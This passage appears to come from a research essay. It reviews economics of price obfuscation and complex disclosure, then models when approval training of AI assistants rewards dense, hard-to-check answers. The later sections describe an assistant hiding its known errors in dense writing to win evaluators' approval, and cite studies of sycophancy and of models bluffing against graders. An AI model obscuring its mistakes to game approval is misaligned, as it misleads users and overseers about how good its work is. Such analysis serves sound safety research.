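Buyers can also struggle to compare prices even when each price is simple on its own. Chioveanu and Zhou (2013), in *Price Competition with Consumer Confusion*, give the example of one shop that prices fruit by the piece and another that prices it by the kilogram. Two sellers can confuse buyers just by using different formats. When there are many sellers and only two formats, some sellers must use the same one, so sellers rely more on formats that are complicated in themselves, and their profits can rise as more sellers enter. Chioveanu and Zhou cite Hortaçsu and Syverson's research on American S&P 500 index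 funds. That market became less concentrated between 1995 and 1999, and the average price rose. This fits the theory, although a change in who was investing could have produced the same pattern.

### Fees that some buyers don't think about

Carlin's confused buyers know there is a price to work out, but in other markets buyers overlook part of the price altogether. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. In a British survey, around half of respondents said they had no idea what their own bank charged for common services.

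A competitor might not profit from telling these buyers the truth, as Gabaix and Laibson explain with an example about hotels. Suppose a room costs $100 to supply and the hotel charges another $20 for extras such as parking and telephone calls, which cost it nothing. Half the guests don't think about the extras when they book and end up paying for them. The other half know about the charges and avoid them, for instance by taking a taxi instead of bringing a car, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $5.

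Competition sets the room price at $90. Unaware guests pay $110 in total and aware guests pay $90, so the hotel takes an average of $100 per guest and just covers its costs. Suppose a rival advertises rooms for $100 with no extra charges and explains in the advertisement what the first hotel is doing. Guests who miss the advertisement compare $90 with $100 and stay with the first hotel. Guests who read it learn about the extras and that they can avoid them. The first hotel will now cost them $95, including the inconvenience, so they stay there too, and the rival gains no guests.

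Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. The first hotel earns $10 on each unaware guest and loses $10 on each aware one, so it has no reason to educate its own customers either. A rival could attract aware guests by charging less than $95 with no extras, but it would lose more than $5 on each. So neither hotel would profit from educating guests, even if advertising were free and everyone believed it.

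Whether the hidden fee survives depends on the share of guests who are unaware. If a hotel discloses the fee, the most it can charge without driving guests to avoid it is $5, which everyone will then pay. If it hides the fee, it can collect $20, but only from the unaware guests. Hiding is the better choice when

share of unaware guests × $20 > $5,

which means when more than a quarter of the guests are unaware. With only a fifth unaware, hotels would openly charge $95 for the room and $5 for the extras, and nobody would go to any trouble to avoid them. The result also depends on the fee being easy to avoid. If avoiding it cost guests $15, the first hotel would cost an aware guest $105, and she would move to the rival.

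The hotels in this example make no extra profit, because competition forces them to pass the money on to the aware guests through the cheap room. This is an important difference from Carlin's model, where the firms keep it. As a result, educating some guests can hurt the others. If the unaware share fell from 50% to 30%, the room price would have to rise to $94, and the remaining unaware guests would pay $114 instead of $110. More guests would also take taxis to avoid paying for a parking space that costs the hotel nothing. Everyone would pay $100 only if the unaware share fell below a quarter.

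People learn from being charged. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that customers pay fewer of these fees the longer they have been with a bank. Gabaix and Laibson expect any particular hidden fee to fade as customers learn about it, but think new customers and new kinds of fee will keep the practice going.

### Testing complexity in the laboratory

The effect of a complicated price is difficult to measure in a real market, because the product is often different too. Laboratory markets avoid this problem. In *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*, Kalaycı (2015) let sellers of an identical product split its price into one, two or three parts. Prices were higher when the buyers were people, whom the sellers could confuse, than when they were robots that always calculated correctly. When the buyers were programmed to behave as in Carlin's model, the more expensive sellers tended to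 choose more complicated prices. The evidence for this was weaker with human buyers.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ran larger experiments with more complicated prices. Beckett (2024), in *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets*, reports that the first had 216 participants and took place at a college in Pennsylvania. Each market had two sellers and two buyers. An object cost its seller 100 tokens and was worth 800 to its buyer, whichever seller it came from. A dollar was worth 550 tokens. Everyone traded for 12 rounds under each of three rules, with new roles and new partners in every round.

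Under the first rule, a seller stated one price. The other two rules let it split the price, into up to eight sub-prices under one and up to 16 under the other. Buyers saw the sub-prices but not their total, so they had to add up each seller's sub-prices to find the cheaper of the two. In theory, buyers can always do this sum, so competition should bring the total down to about 100 tokens under every rule.

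| | One price | Eight sub-prices | 16 sub-prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price that sellers asked, in tokens | 180.8 | 266.1 | 292.5 |
| Average price that buyers paid, in tokens | 159.4 | 236.4 | 271.9 |
| Purchases from the more expensive seller | 1.2% | 12.3% | 17.8% |

With 16 sub-prices instead of one, sellers asked for 62% more and buyers paid 71% more. The share of purchases that were mistakes rose by 16.6 percentage points. Most of the increase had already occurred with eight sub-prices.

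Buyers' mistakes explain only a little of what they lost. Most people still chose the cheaper seller, and the average price paid was only slightly above the lowest price on offer. Buyers lost much more because the lowest price had gone up. Even a buyer who added up every column correctly paid more because other buyers had difficulty, like the free searchers in Ellison and Wolitzky's model.

Beckett used the buyers' choices to estimate a seller's most profitable reply to each possible move by its rival. If the rival charges 101 tokens in the simplest form, undercutting it leaves no profit. The best reply is to charge about 115 tokens and split the total into 16 different amounts, in the hope that somebody adds them up wrongly. If the rival's price is high and complicated, the best reply is a lower and simpler one. No pair of identical prices was stable, which may be why prices neither fell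 to cost nor kept rising. The sellers' actual choices fit this pattern loosely. Those who charged more tended to use more varied sub-prices, but the correlation was only 0.39 with eight sub-prices and 0.25 with 16.

Buyers did not get better with practice, even though after every round they saw the total prices and what they could have earned. They may not have had much reason to try, since a 30-token mistake cost them about five cents and they were asked to decide within about a minute. Someone choosing a mortgage has more time and much more to lose, but the calculation is also much harder than adding 16 whole numbers.

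### What two more sellers did

A second experiment, with 192 people, compared two-seller and four-seller markets. With two sellers, moving from one price to 16 sub-prices raised the average price paid by 69%, from 205.7 to 348.4 tokens. With four, it rose from 126.0 to 164.5 tokens. Beckett's summary reports the second increase as 38%, but 38.4 is the difference in tokens, and the averages imply an increase of about 31%.

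Prices were clearly lower with four sellers than with two, but it is less clear that competition made complexity less effective at raising them. The difference between the two percentage increases was not statistically significant, and the percentages depend on counting the 100 tokens that the object cost to produce as part of the price. When prices were complicated, the sellers' margin above that cost rose from about 106 to 248 tokens in the two-seller markets and from 26 to about 65 in the four-seller markets. Complexity therefore multiplied the margin by a similar amount in both, about 2.4 with two sellers and 2.5 with four. Having four sellers instead of two reduced the margin by about three-quarters, whether prices were simple or complicated.

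Buyers made mistakes 20.1% of the time with four sellers, up from 9.9% with two, across simple and complicated prices together. With 16 sub-prices the rate rose from 14.4% to 27.8%, and with a single price from 5.6% to 14.6%. Some of the increase is expected because a person who picks at random will be wrong about half the time with two sellers and three-quarters of the time with four. If every mistake came from random picking, the rates with 16 sub-prices would mean that about 29% of buyers were guessing in the two-seller markets and 37% in the four-seller ones, a much smaller increase than the near-doubling of the mistake rate. Buyers in the four-seller markets had twice as many columns to add up and chose worse, but they still paid less because all the prices were lower.

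### Shipping charges and structured products

Outside the laboratory, online auctions offer a fairly good test of whether people overlook part of a price, because a seller can list the same item with different shipping charges. A bidder who takes the charge into account should lower her bid by the same amount, leaving the seller's total revenue unchanged. *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression* (Brown, Hossain and Morgan, 2010) tested this with field experiments and a natural experiment. Raising the shipping charge increased revenue when the charge was hard to see, and a seller with a low charge did better by disclosing it. The first result would explain the large shipping charges on Pricewatch. The second suggests that hiding a charge isn't always the best policy, as Carlin's model also implies for low-price sellers. Neither result shows whether a competitor could profit by educating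 buyers, and a shipping charge is usually harder to avoid than hotel parking.

The largest body of field evidence comes from retail structured products, investments that pay households according to a formula tied to share indices or other assets. *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (Célérier and Vallée, 2017) analysed the formulas of about 55,000 of these products, which banks issued in Europe between 2002 and 2010. An earlier working paper by Célérier and Vallée, *Catering to investors through product complexity* (2016), puts the total sold at 1.45 trillion euros across 16 countries.

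One of their examples is Jayanne 4, a product linked to four share indices. Customers of the French bank Crédit Agricole put more than two billion euros into it in 2007. It credited 5% a year for the first three years. After that, it credited 5% in any year when none of the indices was below its starting level, and otherwise nothing. At the end of eight years, investors got their money back plus either the sum of those credits or the average gain of all four indices, whichever was larger. The average gain was calculated from readings every six months and capped at 100%. The description stated all of this, but an investor could have understood every sentence without having any idea what the product was worth. In 2015 it paid 116% of the original investment, which was one percentage point above the guaranteed minimum and equivalent to about 1.8% a year.

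Célérier and Vallée used three measures of complexity: the number of features in the formula, the number of scenarios that could affect the payment, and the length of the description. Complexity increased over the period and did not noticeably drop during the financial crisis. More complex products had higher advertised best-case returns and higher bank markups, and they performed worse for investors. Savings banks, whose customers tend to have lower incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks did. The evidence on performance is weaker than the rest because final payments were available for only 46% of the matured products that made no payments before maturity.

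The working paper cites a study of American structured products as an indication of how large such markups can be. In that study, Henderson and Pearson estimated that banks had overpriced 64 issues of one popular type by almost 8%. In the European data, complexity makes the price difficult to work out and also lets a bank advertise an attractive return that investors will receive only if everything goes well. Carlin's confused buyers choose at random, but these investors may have chosen a product because of the high return its complicated formula made possible.

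### Complexity that comes with the product

Célérier and Vallée considered a more favourable explanation, that complicated formulas divide risk in ways that suit particular investors. A household that wants some exposure to the stock market but cannot afford to lose its savings may need a formula with a guarantee and a ceiling. This could explain why products became more complex over time, and why more complex products tended to be riskier and advertise higher returns. But Célérier and Vallée argue that it doesn't explain why complex products were more profitable for banks, or why complexity and advertised returns both increased when interest rates were low. Investors who missed their earlier returns would be especially receptive to a high advertised return at such times. These correlations can't show what the banks intended, but they fit the less favourable explanation better.

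Theory gives another reason not to treat complexity as a sign of a bad product. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models a designer who chooses both a product's quality and how hard it is for someone else to judge that quality. In this model, low-quality products need not be complex. If the designer's interests move closer to those of the person who accepts or rejects the product, products become both more complex and better.

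Splitting a price into parts can also help buyers. When a hotel charges separately for parking, guests without a car don't have to pay for a space. This would still be true if the hotel listed the charge beside the room price. In the laboratory markets, splitting the price had no such benefit, because buyers got the same object whether its price had one part or 16. Beckett therefore warns against applying the results directly to real markets, where extra fees usually come with extra features.

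A better comparison holds the product fixed and changes only how sellers present the price. Beckett cites a field experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which people were more likely to choose a financial product when its price was split into several parts instead of shown as a single total. The product was worse than an alternative and better in no respect, so extra features cannot explain the choice. But Voester and colleagues reviewed similar research and found that the effect of splitting a price varies a lot with how sellers do it, and that it sometimes makes people less willing to buy.

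## Why don't buyers treat complexity as bad news?

The confused buyers in Carlin's model never take a complicated price as a warning. Even without understanding the price, a more suspicious buyer could assume that a seller with a good one would have stated it plainly, and buy elsewhere. If enough buyers did this, obfuscation would stop being profitable. There is a well-known argument that buyers should reason this way.

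### The unravelling argument

Suppose a sender knows a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and a reader has to guess it. The sender wants the guess to be high and the reader wants it to be accurate. The sender cannot lie but can either state the number plainly or hide it in a report that nobody can decipher.

If every sender hid the number in an indecipherable report, readers would guess the average, 5.5. Senders with a 6 or more would do better to state it. Once they do, an indecipherable report can only mean 5 or less, so readers would guess 3, and senders with a 4 or 5 would state theirs too. Readers would then guess 2, the average of the remaining numbers, so a sender with a 3 also gains by stating it. A sender with a 2 follows, because readers would otherwise guess 1.5. Only senders with a 1 still hide their number, and readers can work out what it is.

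Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) contain two early versions of the argument. In Milgrom's example, a salesman can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the customer can ask for a demonstration. The customer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

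This result depends on several assumptions. Readers must be able to verify statements, or a sender with a 1 could claim to have a 10. Plain disclosure must cost nothing, or a sender with a fairly good number might hide it to save money. Readers must notice when a sender withholds something, which for complexity means noticing that a simpler report was possible. They must also know what the sender wants and work through every step of the reasoning.

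A few careless readers would not be enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose a share *s* of readers guess 5.5 whenever they can't decipher a report, while the rest guess 1. A sender with a 2 who is paid in proportion to the average guess gains by hiding it only if

5.5*s* + 1 × (1 − *s*) > 2,

which means that more than 22% of readers would have to be naive.

### Twenty numbers to add up

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) turned this game into an experiment with 294 people, most of them undergraduates, at a Harvard laboratory. In each of 30 rounds, a computer showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender chose how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20, and the computer picked that many integers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A sender with a 3 could therefore send a 3, or a grid of 20 numbers that added up to 3. The reader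 had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator.

Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and readers earned more when it was closer to the secret number. Everyone could see the payment table. People switched between the two roles at random, and after every round both players learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

The conditions strongly favoured unravelling. Every report was true and complete, a short report cost nothing, and readers could see that any report with more than one number was needlessly long. In theory, only senders with a 1 should have sent long reports, but only 43% of reports contained five numbers or fewer, and 38% contained 15 or more.

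| Secret number | Reports with five numbers or fewer | Reports with 15 numbers or more | Average guess, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 72.8% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 19.0% | 61.6% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 34.4% | 39.0% | 5.2 |
| 7 | 58.3% | 19.8% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 79.6% | 9.4% | 9.6 |

Senders with high numbers mostly behaved as the theory predicts, but the unravelling stopped around the middle of the range. Senders with low numbers gained from long reports because readers guessed too high. When a report contained 20 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.5 and the guess 4.1. About a tenth of the readers of these reports ran out of time, and the computer guessed at random for them. Excluding those random guesses, the average guess was still about half a point too high. Senders with a 2 earned about 12 cents a round more than they would have if readers had always known the number.

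### Suspicious in general, trusting in particular

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked everyone what the average secret number had been when a report contained 16 to 20 numbers. Only 12.6% gave too high an answer, which the researchers classify as naive. The average answer was 2.5, below the true average of 3.6, but the same people's guesses during the game had averaged 4.2. Most of them were too suspicious of long reports in general, yet still not suspicious enough when they read one.

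Overconfidence could explain the difference. Of the 160 people who also took a test with four sums of 20 numbers each, 33.8% overestimated how many they had got right. A reader who hurriedly adds up a long report and gets 7 should suspect that she has made a slip, because the correct total was 7 in only about one in 20 of the reports with 15 or more numbers, and 1, 2 or 3 in more than half. If she trusts her arithmetic, she will guess 7 anyway, however well she understands why people send long reports.

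Jin and colleagues checked this explanation by simulating readers who made arithmetic errors as often as people did in the test. The table gives the average guess minus the secret number for reports with at least 15 numbers, leaving out readers who ran out of time.

| Secret number | Real readers | Simulated readers with correct beliefs | Simulated readers, 12.6% naive | Simulated readers, overconfident |
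|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +0.77 | +0.71 | +0.73 | +0.75 |
| 4 to 7 | +0.10 | −0.18 | −0.15 | +0.02 |
| 8 to 10 | −0.89 | −1.66 | −1.55 | −0.90 |

Even readers with correct beliefs about senders guess far too high on the lowest numbers. Nobody can guess below 1, so any wrong guess about a 1 is too high. A misreading therefore can't hurt a sender with the worst possible number, whatever readers believe.

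The psychological explanations matter more for the other numbers. Readers with correct beliefs would be very doubtful of a large total from a long report. Real readers were much less doubtful, and assuming they were overconfident reproduces their guesses far better than assuming they were naive. Even so, hiding a middling number was risky. On average, readers guessed 0.2 too high when a long report concealed a 5, but almost 0.5 too low when it concealed a 7.

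This evidence for overconfidence is indirect, because the experiment did not vary how confident people were. In a follow-up test, 70 people did more sums after learning how often each answer would occur. They still overestimated the 1s by 0.95 and the 2s by 0.82, compared with 1.33 and 1.27 during the game. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group was too small to rule out a real improvement.

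Experience helped readers only a little. Their average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Senders with a 10 learned to cut their reports from an average of 5.8 numbers to 2.5, while those with a 1 went from 14.5 to 16. Jin, Luca and Martin had run an earlier experiment in which senders could only state the number or stay silent, and repeated feedback brought people close to full unravelling. Feedback probably worked better there because readers who received no report had no total of their own to trust.

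The game closely resembles the case of the assistant that lists the borrower's 72 monthly payments but never adds them up. The answer contains nothing false, and she could find the truth with enough time and care. The incentives are also similar. Approval training rewards an assistant for how good its answer seems to the reader, and the experiment paid senders for a high guess. The resemblance is weaker for a wrong answer, because the senders' reports always contained the truth. Senders also knew exactly how good their number was, whereas an assistant may have only a rough signal that its answer is weak.

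### Vague messages

A message can also be easy to read but leave out the important detail. A college ranked tenth, for example, may call itself a "top 10" college. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) tested this kind of vagueness with 158 people in Munich. Each sender had a number from 0 to 5 and could either send a message about it or say nothing. Under a flexible rule, the message could state any range that contained the number, while under a precise rule it had to state the exact number.

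With the flexible rule, a sender who has a 2 does best to say "2 to 5". A sophisticated reader realises that a sender with a 3 would have said "3 to 5", and so guesses 2. A naive reader takes the middle of the range and guesses 3.5. In the experiment, guesses clustered at the bottom and the middle of the range, and Deversi and colleagues classified 57% of readers as sophisticated and the rest as naive. Senders exploited naive readers much as the theory predicts, except that senders with a 1 usually said nothing.

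This naive share is much larger than the 12.6% in the experiment with long sums, but the two figures measure different things because Deversi and colleagues classified people by their guesses, whereas Jin and colleagues used their stated beliefs. Readers of vague messages also learned from experience. Under the flexible rule, the average guess fell from 32% of the way up the possible range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, though it remained too high.

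When senders had to be precise or stay silent, the share who disclosed anything fell from 75% to 52%. In theory this makes sophisticated readers worse off, because they can infer from "2 to 5" that the number is 2, while silence could mean 0, 1 or 2. Naive readers should benefit, since senders with good numbers now state them exactly and silence is less misleading than an optimistic range.

The experiment supports the second prediction better than the first. Naive readers' average error fell by about 0.25, which was statistically significant, while sophisticated readers' error rose, but not significantly. Across all readers, the error fell by only 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. Deversi and colleagues found a clear overall improvement, of 0.16, only when they left out the 30% of rounds in which senders had not followed the theory. They argue that professional marketers would make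 fewer such mistakes than the laboratory participants. That is reasonable, but they decided on this test after the main result turned out weak.

### Buyers who avoid complicated offers

Other research suggests that many people do penalise complexity. *Pricing and obfuscation with complexity averse consumers* (Edwards, 2018) reviews several experiments in which people offered less for complicated lotteries, or avoided them, regardless of the risk. In a retail experiment by Homburg and colleagues, buyers were less likely to accept complicated promotions, which they associated with higher prices and less fairness. Some firms seem to have noticed. British supermarkets have replaced multi-buy offers with simple regular prices, and Ryanair has advertised "low fares, made simple".

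Edwards added this behaviour to a model of confusing prices by assuming that some confused buyers choose the simpler offer instead of choosing at random. In the earlier example, two sellers who could each complicate their price used simple prices half the time, and their 100 buyers paid $60 on average. If half of the confused buyers chose the simpler offer, the sellers would use simple prices 75% of the time and the average would fall to $35. A seller who complicates its price now loses some customers. As simple prices become more common, more buyers can also compare them, so the sellers compete harder.

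Obfuscation may still persist, because sellers earn nothing if they all use simple prices that everyone understands. Edwards found that, unless every confused buyer avoids complexity, sellers give up obfuscation completely only if some buyers are confused even by simple prices. Suppose this is true of 20 of the 100 buyers. The profit from these 20 is just enough to keep both sellers using simple prices, at an average of $20. Teaching those 20 buyers to compare simple prices would bring obfuscation back and raise the average to $35.

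Buyers can dislike complexity without treating it as evidence about the offer. Homburg and colleagues' buyers did seem to draw a conclusion about prices. But Edwards also cites a study by Lesgards and colleagues in which people chose simple tariffs over complicated ones that would have suited them better, so the complexity they avoided wasn't hiding a bad deal. In a version of Edwards's model where sellers choose how complicated their offers are before setting prices, the simpler seller charges more on average. Buyers who avoid complexity then pay the most, although their behaviour lowers prices for everyone else.

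These findings don't necessarily contradict the experiment with long sums. A buyer who dislikes a confusing offer can go to another seller without working out how bad the offer is. Jin and colleagues' readers had only one report and had to estimate a number from it. Avoidance therefore helps most when a simpler alternative is available. Even then, not all buyers avoid complexity, and households have put billions of euros into products like Jayanne 4.

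### When some complexity is necessary

Readers in the experiment with long sums knew that nobody needed a sum of 20 numbers to report a 3. Outside the laboratory, readers often can't tell how much complexity is needed. General Electric's annual filing with the US financial regulator for 2014 ran to 257 pages, and an outsider would struggle to say how many pages a company of that size could have left out.

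Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, found that reports of very good news can be as complex as reports of very bad news. They sorted companies' quarterly results from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how share prices moved around the announcement. On four measures of complexity, reports in the groups with the best and worst news were harder to read than those in the middle. The differences were small, with one standard readability score varying by a fraction of a point around 19.6. The pattern remained when they controlled for complexity that the companies could not have avoided.

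They argue that managers with excellent news need technical detail to convey it to expert investors, while managers with terrible news add irrelevant detail to hide it. Managers with middling news keep their reports simple. In one possible outcome of the model, share prices rise on average after a complicated report and fall after a simple one. An investor who took every complicated report as bad news would then be wrong more often than right.

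When some reports have to be complex, other senders can also get away with unnecessary complexity, even if readers reason perfectly. In the game with numbers from 1 to 10, suppose one sender in five has to send an indecipherable report whatever the number is. Such a report no longer proves that the number is 1, so a sender with a 2 can hide among those who had no choice. The process settles when all senders with a 1, 2 or 3 send indecipherable reports, and readers who see one correctly infer that the number is about 3.6 on average. Senders with higher numbers report plainly if they can. Hiding becomes easier as more honest senders have to be complicated.

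To penalise obfuscation without penalising necessary detail, readers must be able to tell when a simpler message would have done, learn the truth afterwards, and connect it with how the message was written. Even this may not be enough. Readers in Jin and colleagues' study knew that the long reports were unnecessary, and after every round they saw the truth beside the report's length. They learned to expect low numbers behind long reports, but when given one to read, they still guessed too high.

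The borrower who gets the page-long loan answer is in a much worse position. She doesn't know how long a correct answer needs to be. If she switches banks as advised, her monthly payment will fall, so the advice will seem to have worked. She will discover the loss only if she compares her total savings with the fee, and even then she may not connect the mistake with the length of the answer.

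## When would approval training reward answers that are hard to check?

A dense answer gains approval when evaluators miss its mistakes and loses approval when they find it tiresome to read. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how often the assistant is wrong. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers can illustrate how these effects combine, but its thresholds are not estimates for any real assistant.

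### Accuracy and checking cost

Suppose an assistant gives the right answer with probability *q*. Evaluators catch a wrong answer with probability *d*, which falls as the checking cost rises. They also reject any answer, right or wrong, with probability *k* because it is hard to read, and they approve everything else. Expected approval is then

(1 − *k*) × (1 − (1 − *q*) × *d*)

In a hypothetical case, evaluators catch 60% of the errors in plain answers and never reject a plain answer as unreadable. They catch only 20% of the errors in dense answers, but they reject 10% of all dense answers for being hard to read.

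| | Approval of plain answers | Approval of dense answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | 100% | 90% |
| The answer is wrong | 40% | 72% |
| The assistant is right 90% of the time | 94% | 88% |
| The assistant is right 50% of the time | 70% | 81% |

Dense writing lowers approval of a right answer by 10 percentage points and raises approval of a wrong one by 32. If *q* is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, the two effects balance when 10*q* = 32(1 − *q*), or at a *q* of about 0.76. Dense answers therefore get more approval than plain ones only when the assistant's accuracy is below that level.

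The result also depends on how well evaluators can check a plain answer. If they caught only 30% of plain errors, they would approve 70% of plain wrong answers, and density would raise that by only two points. The assistant would then have to be wrong more than five times out of six for density to increase its overall approval. So the incentive to write densely is strongest on questions where the assistant often fails and a plain error would be easy to notice. The loan question is an example, because the borrower could tell that the one-sentence answer was wrong.

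Impatient readers reduce the reward for dense answers. If an assistant is right half the time, the gain from density disappears when evaluators reject more than about 22% of dense answers as unreadable. If it is right 90% of the time, the threshold is about 4%.

Researchers often describe an imperfect grader by how often it rewards wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes automatic grading this way. In the simplest version, the chance of approval depends only on whether the answer is right, so an assistant could gain nothing by changing its style. Here density raises the share of wrong answers approved from 40% to 72% and the share of right answers rejected from zero to 10%, so style affects the reward even when accuracy doesn't change.

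### An assistant that can tell when it is wrong

An assistant that knew which of its answers were wrong could write only the wrong ones densely. Approval of those answers would rise from 40% to 72%, while approval of the right answers would stay at 100%. If half its answers were wrong, its overall approval would be 86%, compared with 81% if it wrote everything densely. If only 10% were wrong, its overall approval would still rise from 94% to about 97%.

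Impatient readers are also less effective at discouraging this selective habit. Evaluators would have to reject half of all dense answers as unreadable before the habit stopped increasing approval. If they rejected 30%, an assistant that was right half the time would not benefit from writing everything densely, but it would still benefit from hiding the errors it knew about.

The assistant can get some of this gain with only a rough sense of its own confidence. Suppose half the questions are easy and it answers 90% of them correctly, while the other half are hard and it answers 50% correctly. It can't tell which of its answers are wrong, but it can tell easy questions from hard ones. If it writes plainly on the easy questions and densely on the hard ones, it gets 87.5% approval, compared with 82% for writing everything plainly and about 85% for writing everything densely.

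Density is then a warning sign, because about 96% of the plain answers that evaluators approve are right, but only 56% of the dense ones. An evaluator who knew this would be more suspicious of dense answers, and if enough evaluators were, dense writing would no longer increase approval, as in the unravelling argument. A reward model would not learn this difference in accuracy from approvals alone, however many it received, because on the hard questions people approved the dense answers more often.

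### What do evaluators do when they cannot tell?

The evaluators considered so far approve any readable answer in which they find no error. A stricter evaluator might approve only answers she can confirm are right. Suppose she can confirm 60% of right answers when they are plain and 20% when they are dense, and also rejects 10% of dense answers as unreadable. An assistant that is right half the time would win her approval 30% of the time with plain answers and 9% with dense ones. In a mixed group of evaluators, dense answers would win more approval than plain ones only if more than about two-thirds of the group approved by default.

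Economists have found the same dependence in models where one person decides whether to accept what another proposes. Perez-Richet and Prady (2012), in *Complicating to Persuade?*, consider a sender who submits a report to a certifier. The certifier can see how complex the report is, decides how thoroughly to understand it, and then approves or rejects it. If *p* is the share of good submissions, the certifier leans towards approval when

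(1 − *p*) × cost of approving a bad one < *p* × cost of rejecting a good one.

If 80% of submissions are good, a certifier leans towards approval unless a wrong approval is at least four times as bad as a wrong rejection. A certifier who leans towards approval becomes less selective as reports get more complex, so senders may add complexity. When the certifier leans towards rejection, senders simplify.

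A more accurate assistant has fewer errors to hide, but its record also gives evaluators a better reason to approve answers they can't check.

Asriyan and colleagues also consider that a buyer may mistake a good product for a bad one. If she is very optimistic, even the designer of a good product will complicate it, because studying it could only put her off. If she is very pessimistic, even the designer of a bad product will simplify it in the hope that she mistakes it for a good one. Bad products are more complex than good ones only between these extremes. An assistant facing very trusting evaluators might therefore write everything densely. Finding that its right and wrong answers are equally dense would rule out a habit of making wrong answers denser, but it would not show that density had no effect on approval.

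The default that real evaluators apply to answers they can't check probably depends on how developers collect the feedback. A rater who must mark an answer right or wrong has to judge even the ones she can't follow, while a user can move on without rating them. In Han and colleagues' work with heart reactions, a reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so the assistant would not have benefited just because a reader couldn't find a mistake. But people also give hearts for warmth or enthusiasm, which they can do without checking the answer.

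### Which parts of the market models carry over?

The market models suggest the following correspondences, some of them much closer than others.

| In a market | In approval training | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| High price | Hidden error | Poorly. A seller wants a high price, but an assistant would win more approval by being right. |
| Search cost | Checking cost | Well. Both are time and skill that people spend to learn what they are getting. |
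| Buyers | Raters or users | Well for users. Raters do not have to live with the answer. |
| Buyers who search for free | Experts and automatic tests | Well, if their verdicts affect the reward. |
| Profit | Reward | Well as an influence on behaviour, though the assistant cannot spend it. |
| Rival sellers | Other answers to the same question | Partly. The same assistant has often written all of them. |

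The most important difference between sellers and assistants is that a seller gains from a higher price, but an assistant gains nothing from a larger error. A seller that can keep its customers from looking elsewhere will raise its price, and in Ellison and Wolitzky's model the double deviation pushes prices up to the monopoly level. In the approval model, a plain right answer gets 100% approval and a dense wrong one gets 72%, so the assistant always does better by being right if it can. Obfuscation only reduces the approval it loses when it is wrong. The incentive to obfuscate should therefore shrink as assistants improve at a given kind of question, whereas sellers always want a higher price.

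However, errors could grow indirectly, because approval for dense wrong answers would reduce the training pressure to become accurate. If dense wrong answers earn 72% approval, correcting them adds at most 28 points, compared with 60 points if they were plain.

### Does the assistant have a rival?

A user who gives a single answer a thumbs-up is like a monopolist's customer in Ellison and Wolitzky's model. She has no other answer to look for, so the assistant can't gain by discouraging her from searching. Hiding an error can still earn her approval, because it changes what she believes about the answer.

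In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees both answers on the screen, so she doesn't have to search for an alternative. A long answer could still use up the time she has to check the other one. That would do little to help a wrong answer beat a right one, since she wouldn't have found an error in the right answer anyway.

When raters compare two answers, whether density helps a wrong one depends on what they do when they are unsure. Suppose a rater compares a wrong answer with a plain, right one. She picks the right answer if she spots the error and chooses at random otherwise. If she spots the error 60% of the time in a plain wrong answer and 20% of the time in a dense one, the plain version would win 20% of these comparisons and the dense version 40%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model would score the dense version about one point higher. But if she chose the more readable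 answer whenever she was unsure, the dense version would never win. A preference for clarity has much more effect here than when people rate one answer at a time, because the rater has a readable alternative to choose.

Answers also compete during training. Many procedures sample several answers to a question and compare each one's reward with the group's average. An answer rated on its own with a thumbs-up therefore still competes with others for reinforcement, even though no reader sees them together.

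### Training reinforces what the assistant already does

The training step makes some of the answers that the assistant has already produced more likely and others less likely. It involves no planning, unlike a shopkeeper thinking of a new way to hide a fee and trying it the next day.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a trait grows under this process. In the idealised version of RLHF that they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that increases with its reward:

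new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training optimizes for approval. When this optimization is weak, a trait becomes more common if answers with it receive higher reward on average than answers without it, counting only answers the assistant was already likely to give. The size of the change depends on the share of answers with the trait multiplied by the share without it, so training can't reinforce dense writing in an assistant that never writes densely.

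Shapira and colleagues applied this condition to agreement with a user's false beliefs, but it applies to any trait. For density, it gives the same threshold as the approval model. On a question the assistant gets right half the time, dense answers average 81% approval and plain ones 70%, so training makes answers denser. On a question it gets right 90% of the time, training makes them less dense.

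Stronger training can reverse the result. The plain right answer has the highest reward, so a large enough β favours it over all the others. If plain right, plain wrong, dense right and dense wrong answers start out equally common, gentle training makes dense answers slightly more common, while very strong training makes them rarer. But if the assistant never produces a right answer to the question, stronger training makes dense wrong answers more common relative to plain wrong ones.

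Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a similar threshold in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained small language models with an automatic grader instead of human evaluators. In one task, a model had to either call a Python function correct or call it buggy and give an input on which it failed. Because a test can confirm a failure but no number of tests can prove a function correct, they gave a reward *b* whenever the model said "correct" and a reward *r* for an input that exposed a bug. If the model finds such an input in a fraction *p* of its attempts, bluffing that a buggy function is correct should earn more reward on average than looking for the bug when *b* is greater than *p* × *r*.

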